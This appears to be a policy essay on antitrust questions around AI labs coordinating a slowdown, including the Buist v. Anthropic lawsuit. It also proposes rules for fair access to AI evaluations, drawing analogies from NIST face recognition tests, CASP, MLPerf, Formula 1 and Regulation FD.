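On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for leading labs to improve their models more slowly. He wanted the government to mediate or at least enable talks between labs, which he thought would require a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements but saw no need to wait for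 an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

Officials reacted coldly. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson called this a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors and an exemption would make matters worse. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

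By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they wanted as broad and covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the safety conversations Amodei had mentioned. The administration was unsympathetic, and so were critics on the left. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

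Ferguson's concern is reasonable for tests as well as for the pace of development. If a few labs were exempt from antitrust law and could jointly design the safety tests that everyone had to pass, a smaller lab would lose the protection of cases such as *Allied Tube*. The concern is a weaker objection to a waiver that covers only the exchange of dangerous findings, because a lab cannot easily use a jailbreak report to keep others out, except by withholding it.

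### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other paying subscribers across the country. The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges an agreement to slow the improvement of AI models and does not concern access to tests.

The plaintiffs make a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. According to Levine (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, they argue that subscribers pay for a steady stream of improvements, so subscribers overpay if the price stays the same while progress slows. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

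The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their deal in public, whereas most antitrust plaintiffs have to search for a secret one. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour of Amodei's essay. Altman agreed that labs needed to "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it. According to the complaint, company representatives had been meeting regularly since July, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

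The plaintiffs also treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own. Huamani reports that they argue the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing to slow down together.

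The case has weaknesses. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and several executives endorsing an essay may show only that they share an opinion. The evidence is weakest against SpaceXAI, which Lehane did not include among OpenAI's partners. A cautious company might also ask for a waiver before making any agreement. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected products on sale, which makes damages hard to calculate, though they could still seek an order against future harm. Lehane's confirmation is probably their best evidence, but its value depends on whether the labs were discussing safety methods or the speed of development.

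If the plaintiffs prove that the labs agreed to slow down, the labs may struggle to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their agreement not to bid against each other on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left that judgement to Congress.

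By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies. None had yet responded, and their responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The court had not certified a class or tested any of the allegations, and the first case conference is set for 23 December.

### Safety cooperation under existing law

Many antitrust specialists think labs can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that several existing options offer different degrees of protection and oversight. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of experts with varied political views about an exemption. Most opposed one, and the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned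 of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated openly without clear limits.

One expert, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected to letting agencies or courts weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all. This objection is much stronger against an agreement on how fast to improve models than against one on how to test them. Labs that share a safety test can still compete to build the best model, and a common test may help customers compare the results.

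The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research, including testing. It requires courts to judge such work under the rule of reason, and if participants notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. A joint project to build jailbreak tests could plausibly qualify, but a pact to slow AI development probably would not, because the Act excludes most agreements that restrict the participants' other research.

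Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2014 the department cleared a platform on which companies could share information about cyberattacks. Such letters can take months, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the antitrust agencies promised answers on health projects within seven days. A letter does not prevent private lawsuits such as *Buist*, so labs may still want an exemption even if the government has no objection to their plans.

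Congress could avoid the antitrust problem with a slowdown by giving the decision to a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities. Companies that only obeyed such a requirement would not need to agree with each other to slow down. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

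## Rules for giving labs equal access to tests

Courts seldom force the owner of a test to share it, so equal access depends mostly on rules that testers, governments and labs adopt. Such rules have existed for years in face recognition, protein research, motor racing and the stock market, and AI testers could copy some of them. But people who call for fair access want different things.

### Four meanings of fairness

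Fair access can mean that every lab gets the same number of attempts, the same information and the same number of hours with expert testers. It can also mean that tests are open to any lab that meets published criteria. A third meaning is that access depends on need or risk, so testers spend most of their time on labs without their own experts or on the most dangerous models. The least demanding meaning requires only disclosure, so access can be unequal as long as everyone can see what each lab received.

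Suppose a government institute has 60 expert-days to spend, and a thorough test of one model takes at least 30. Lab A has the most capable model and a large red team. Lab B has a slightly less capable model and a red team. Lab C is a start-up with a weaker model and nobody to test it.

| Rule | Days for A | Days for B | Days for C | Tested thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same access for all | 20 | 20 | 20 | None |
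| Published criterion (a minimum capability) | 30 | 30 | 0 | A and B |
| Risk | 40 | 20 | 0 | A |
| Need | 15 | 15 | 30 | C |
| Disclosure only | 60 | 0 | 0 | A |

Dividing testing time equally gives every lab a test too short to be of much use. Rules based on risk and rules based on need favor different labs, because the labs with the most dangerous models can usually afford their own testers. A disclosure rule would allow any division, including the one in the table, but C's customers would at least know that the institute had never examined C's model.

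The conflict mostly disappears for software and other resources that are easy to copy, because giving them to one lab takes nothing from another. Expert time is scarce, and it seems best to allocate it by risk, since the public has the most to lose from a dangerous model. Publishing the criteria would still let labs know in advance whether they are likely to qualify.

### Face recognition tests on sealed images

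NIST tests face recognition software on images that developers never see. Developers send compiled programs to NIST, and NIST runs them on its own computers. Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist, called sealed data the gold standard because it "reduces the opportunities to cheat", according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

Developers can still learn from their scores, so NIST also limits how often they can enter. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that a developer may normally submit one program every four months, partly to slow down tuning to the test data. NIST still applies this limit to its main tests. Under the same limit, Meta would have needed almost nine years to enter the 27 versions it tried on Arena before releasing Llama 4.

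Developers cannot hide bad results either. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), developers cannot enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its program. Entrants also need an organisational email address and a genuine website, which makes it harder to gain extra attempts through fake companies. If a program tries to contact an outside server, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

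Developers accept these terms because customers want the results. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* reports that a NIST evaluation is expected or required for many public and private contracts. An AI tester with less influence over buyers would find it harder to impose such strict rules.

### Protein structures that nobody knows yet

CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, takes place every two years and needs no permanent secret test. Its organisers ask experimental laboratories for molecules whose structures the laboratories are about to determine. They publish each molecule's sequence, and the entrants predict its shape. According to PDBj, the Japanese branch of the Protein Data Bank, the laboratories must keep their data out of papers, talks and databases until the modelling phase ends. The structures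 need to stay secret for only a few months and can then be released without harming the contest.

According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, teams have two weeks for most predictions and automatic servers have 72 hours. Each team may normally submit up to five models. Independent assessors, who cannot compete in the parts they judge, then compare the predictions with the experiments. CASP (2026) is open to everyone and publishes all predictions, so a team that was lucky with one of its five models cannot hide the other four. Teams that don't describe their methods get no recognition from the assessors.

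CASP also makes up for some differences in computing power. In the second stage of its 2026 round, it gave all teams large sets of predictions made with software based on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, so small groups could start from predictions they might not have been able to produce themselves.

Teams can get round the rules because they run their own systems, and the organisers cannot easily check how much human help a prediction received. A research group can also enter both an expert team and an automatic server, though CASP requires it to register them separately under different names.

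AI testers would struggle to find questions as cheaply as CASP, which uses protein structures that laboratories determine anyway. For AI tests, someone has to persuade or pay mathematicians to write new problems. The group First Proof came close to CASP's method when it published research problems a week before their solutions. Using new questions in each round also makes it hard to compare results between rounds.

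### MLPerf and review by competitors

MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its entrants, mostly makers and sellers of hardware, check one another's work. MLCommons, the industry group that runs MLPerf, requires all entrants to submit their results and code by the same deadline. Half an hour later, it sends a summary of everyone's results to the entrants but not to the public.

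Each entrant must review at least one other submission and can file objections. A committee tries to settle them by discussion. If that fails, the entrants vote, with one vote each. Companies may vote on objections to their own entries because their competitors have votes too, which the rules call a "balance of interests". MLCommons then publishes all the results at once, so no company can claim a record while others wait for their scores.

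This system gives every entrant the same timetable and a chance to inspect its competitors' methods. It also takes a lot of work, because entrants must start attending meetings at least eight weeks before the deadline and supply engineers for the reviews. The rules also have a gap, since a company can withdraw its results up to 19 days after seeing everyone else's. NIST's face recognition rules are stricter about withdrawals.

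One MLPerf rule would have suited the Llama 4 case. A company may enter hardware that is not yet on sale, but it must enter the finished product in a later round and do at least as well, allowing for noise. Otherwise MLCommons marks the earlier result invalid. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also require that advertising compare MLPerf results only with other compatible MLPerf results.

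MLPerf was still running in September 2025, when MLCommons published another round of results, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). AI labs could use reviews like MLPerf's to check one another's scaffolds and settings on ordinary benchmarks. They would probably refuse to do this for safety tests, because a reviewer from a competing lab might see an unreleased model or a working attack.

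### Formula 1's sliding limits

Formula 1 gives its most successful teams the least aerodynamic testing. From 2022 to 2025, a team's wind-tunnel allowance depended on its place in the championship:

allowance = 65% + 5% × championship position

The baseline was 320 runs in each period of about eight weeks, so the leading team got 224 runs and the tenth got 368. Similar limits applied to computer simulations of airflow. Officials recalculated the allowances midway through each season.

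The limits did not stop strong teams from winning. Red Bull lost a further tenth of its allowance because it overspent in 2021. This reduced its share to 63%, but it still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023. McLaren won the team championship in 2024 and again in 2025, despite starting that year with the smallest allowance.

A sliding limit would do even less about luck on a leaderboard. Suppose the top lab could test seven versions privately before a launch and the tenth-placed lab could test twelve. If errors were as large as those in Cohere's Arena experiment, picking the best score would add about 15 points for the top lab and 18 for the other. The limit would have more effect on how many user prompts each lab receives, because a lab that tests 71% more versions gets roughly 71% more prompts.

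Allowing the leading lab fewer safety tests than its rivals, as Formula 1 does with wind tunnel time, would be a mistake. The leading lab's model is often the most dangerous, so it needs more testing than the others. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because labs could run unlimited tests in private, whereas Formula 1's officials have only a small number of wind tunnels to monitor.

### Regulation FD

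The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") in 2000 to stop listed companies from giving important news to favoured analysts and investors first. A company that deliberately gives them such news must publish it at the same time. If an executive discloses it by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within a day. Companies may still share it privately with people who have a duty to keep it confidential, such as their lawyers, or who agree to do so.

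In 2022 AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million to settle a case under the rule over private calls to analysts at about 20 firms. The economists Gomes, Gorton and Madureira found in 2007 that small companies' cost of capital rose after the rule took effect, because they could not fully replace their private conversations with analysts.

A similar rule for AI would cover information about a shared test. If an evaluator told one lab about a coming change to the scoring or topics, it would have to tell every lab. It could still report a model's weaknesses privately to the model's developer. Following the rule would take little effort, but a private tip from a tester to an engineer is hard to detect, and AI testing has no equivalent of the SEC to investigate. Cautious testers might also stop answering labs' questions, which would hurt inexperienced labs most.

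### Capping private entries and publishing every score

Singh and colleagues proposed two main rules for private tests on Arena. Arena should permanently publish every score, and it should set a public limit on how many private versions each lab can test at a time, for example three. These rules would give labs more equal chances of a lucky score and more equal shares of users' data.

A limit on simultaneous tests still lets a lab test many versions in succession. With errors as large as those in Cohere's experiment, the best of three equally good versions gains about 9 points through luck, compared with about 22 for the best of 27. If each test takes a week, a lab that runs three at a time can try 12 versions in four weeks and gain about 18 points. A limit on the total number of tests before each launch would work better, though a lab could still get around it by entering versions through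 a partner or buying similar feedback from another company.

Publishing every score would let readers see how many versions a lab had tried and account for luck. But labs would have to reveal failed experiments and hints about coming products, so some might stop testing early versions in public. Delaying publication by a few months would reduce this problem. NIST's face recognition tests show that a limit on submissions and full publication can work together, but Arena has adopted neither.

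Singh and colleagues also want Arena to prioritize showing pairs of models whose relative strength is least certain, and to retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models. The sampling rule would collect votes where they are most informative. The retirement rule would distribute data more evenly, but Arena might have to remove a good proprietary model while keeping a weaker open one. Publishing a complete list of retired models, which Arena now does, doesn't have this drawback.

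### Tests that no lab can see

NIST has applied the idea of sealed data to AI in its AI Technology Evaluation, an open programme it launched in July 2026. Researchers and companies can supply data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST plans to publish each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty, and eventually to offer hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026).

The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. Its first tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. NIST describes them as image-analysis tasks for models that handle both pictures and text. They differ greatly from the coding and reasoning tests that labs advertise, and NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that results may not carry over to other tasks.

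Sealed tests keep the questions from every lab, but labs can still have unequal access to testing places. NIST tests models in order of arrival, which favours labs that hear about the programme early and have staff ready to apply. The road map sets no limit on entries per developer, so one lab could also fill much of a short queue. A limit like the one for face recognition would help, and NIST could use the Ladder method so that repeated scores reveal less about the test.

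The hardest question is where the model runs. If NIST sends questions to a lab's own servers, the lab could record them, but if the lab gives NIST the model, it hands over its most valuable asset. NIST promises to treat data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material. That may satisfy a small developer, but a leading lab with a model worth billions would probably want stronger protection.

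### Disclosure and pooled funding

Disclosure lets readers discount a score that may have benefited from unequal access, though it does not make access equal. A useful statement would name who paid for a test, who can read the questions and answers, and how many model versions each lab tried, and it would take almost no effort to produce. After Epoch AI revealed which FrontierMath problems OpenAI owned, it could publish separate scores for the problems OpenAI had seen and those OpenAI had not.

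Labs can weaken disclosure with vague wording or confidentiality clauses. Evaluators should therefore refuse any contract that stops them from naming a sponsor without permission, as Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath did.

Pooled funding lets several labs pay for a test without any of them owning it. An independent board would commission the questions and keep them secret from all the contributors. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pools money in this way, and started in 2023 with more than $10 million from four labs and several philanthropists. But the fund pays outside researchers and does not guarantee labs equal access to a test.

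The cost is modest for large labs, but each has a reason to let the others pay. Fees based on revenue would make the scheme affordable for small labs, though a large contributor could still gain influence by threatening to leave. CASP has faced a version of this problem. According to a report by the news site STAT, relayed by science forum user boboviz (2025), Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to fund the contest for about a year. A DeepMind scientist also sits on its advisory board. CASP is less exposed than FrontierMath was, because even a competitor that funds it cannot obtain structures that the experimental laboratories have not yet released.

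### Free tools and help for small developers

Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, equalises access to tools. The British government pays to maintain it, and users pay only for their own computing. Anyone can use it, so it is one of the few measures on this list that already work at scale. However, it can't supply experts or secret questions. A lab can also choose a favourable scaffold within Inspect, so two scores produced with it are not necessarily comparable.

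The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a provision meant to help small developers with testing. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose serious, large-scale risks normally have to bring in independent evaluators, and small and medium-sized companies can ask the EU's AI Office for support or resources.

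This is access by need, not a right to a test, because the AI Office decides whether to help. The help draws on the EU's budget and its limited supply of experts. A lab with 200 employees and little revenue can qualify as a small company even if investors have given it billions. Developers may also skip the outside evaluation if a new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, which helps companies that already have a tested model for comparison. It is unclear how much help small developers have received so far.

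### Published criteria and independent assessors

The secret US framework for reviewing advanced models is the strongest argument for publishing criteria. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts it with government reviews of drugs and vehicles, which use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can examine.

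The US government was more open about AI in 2023, when it invited organisations to join a consortium supporting its new AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) set out what they had to contribute and which agreement they had to sign. Any organisation could find out how to apply, although membership did not entitle a lab to a test.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, proposes two changes to the current framework. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform.

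Published criteria would mainly equalise customers' access to new models. A water utility, for instance, could see whether it qualified. But labs could still favour their own customers when proposing partners, unless eligible organisations could also apply directly to the government. The assessors would mainly equalise how officials treat models, because a second group of experts could notice if officials judged similar models differently.

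Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money but considers the cost manageable, because the proposed centres already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Labs may worry more about the time, since reviews can already delay a launch.

These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, which is an advantage over most private evaluators. But they rely on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The NSA sponsors one of the centres Liu suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, which would make it an awkward choice to check the NSA's decisions. The government has not adopted the proposal.

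### The auditors six companies agreed to hire

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety pledge that six companies signed in September 2026, includes outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour. An internal team checks the controls, an external auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

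The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that they committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board review by then.

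The commitments could give all six companies a minimum level of outside scrutiny, whether or not they already work with government testers, but they do not guarantee access to equally good auditors. Six large companies are looking for auditors in the same few weeks, and experienced evaluators such as METR are already short of time, so smaller labs may have to wait longer or pay more.

A company could meet the deadline without learning much. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no completion date. A lab could therefore sign a contract in December, limit what the auditor sees and postpone the difficult work. The auditor's task is also uncertain. In the September accord, it is to assess the company's controls, while in the December statement it is to monitor model safety, which could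 require testing the models directly.

The labs will choose their own auditors, just as companies choose their financial auditors. In the United States, a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, but the accord creates no such body for AI. Duball reports that officials announced no way to enforce the accord. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If customers come to expect those standards, other labs will have to meet rules that their competitors wrote.

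*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) makes recommendations on vague commitments and public transparency, among other things. Labs could avoid similar weaknesses in the new audits by naming the auditor, describing what it was allowed to examine and publishing a summary of the result. Competitors and customers could then tell a thorough audit from a brief one.

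### What to publish and what to keep secret

Labs can have equal access to a test without seeing all of its material. NIST publishes the technical rules of its face recognition tests and describes the kinds of images they use, but does not release the images. One set contains child-exploitation images, which developers in most countries may not legally possess. Grother and colleagues tell developers what makes these faces hard to recognise, such as unusual angles and objects blocking the face, so every developer can prepare without seeing the images. Testers could treat dangerous chemistry questions the same way.

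Keeping test questions secret makes errors in them harder to find, as the audit of FrontierMath showed. Experts who work for no lab could check the questions before use. If the questions are harmless, testers could also publish some of them every year and write replacements. At the fees Epoch AI paid contributors, replacing 100 of 300 problems each year would cost at most about $100,000, plus the cost of staff and checking. Testers would have to keep dangerous questions secret for longer, perhaps permanently, and rely on the experts alone to find errors.

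Red-team findings are harder to share fairly, because a working attack is dangerous to publish but useful to every affected lab. In the software industry, when a flaw affects several products, a coordinator can warn all the makers privately and agree with them on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to fix one.

Government testers could adapt this practice by first telling the lab whose model they attacked, giving it a short time to respond, and then warning other affected labs. Leaving details about the first lab's systems out of these warnings would make labs more willing to give testers access. A fixed publication date would be riskier than it is for ordinary software, because a lab may block one version of a jailbreak without removing the underlying weakness. Testers could instead publish the general type of attack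 and keep the exact prompts private.

Someone would still have to decide which labs can receive the prompts. Size is a poor criterion, since a small lab's users need protection too. A published security standard would be fairer, perhaps with help for labs that cannot yet meet it. Developers of downloadable models would gain less from these warnings because they cannot fix copies people have already downloaded, but they could still correct the weakness in their next release.
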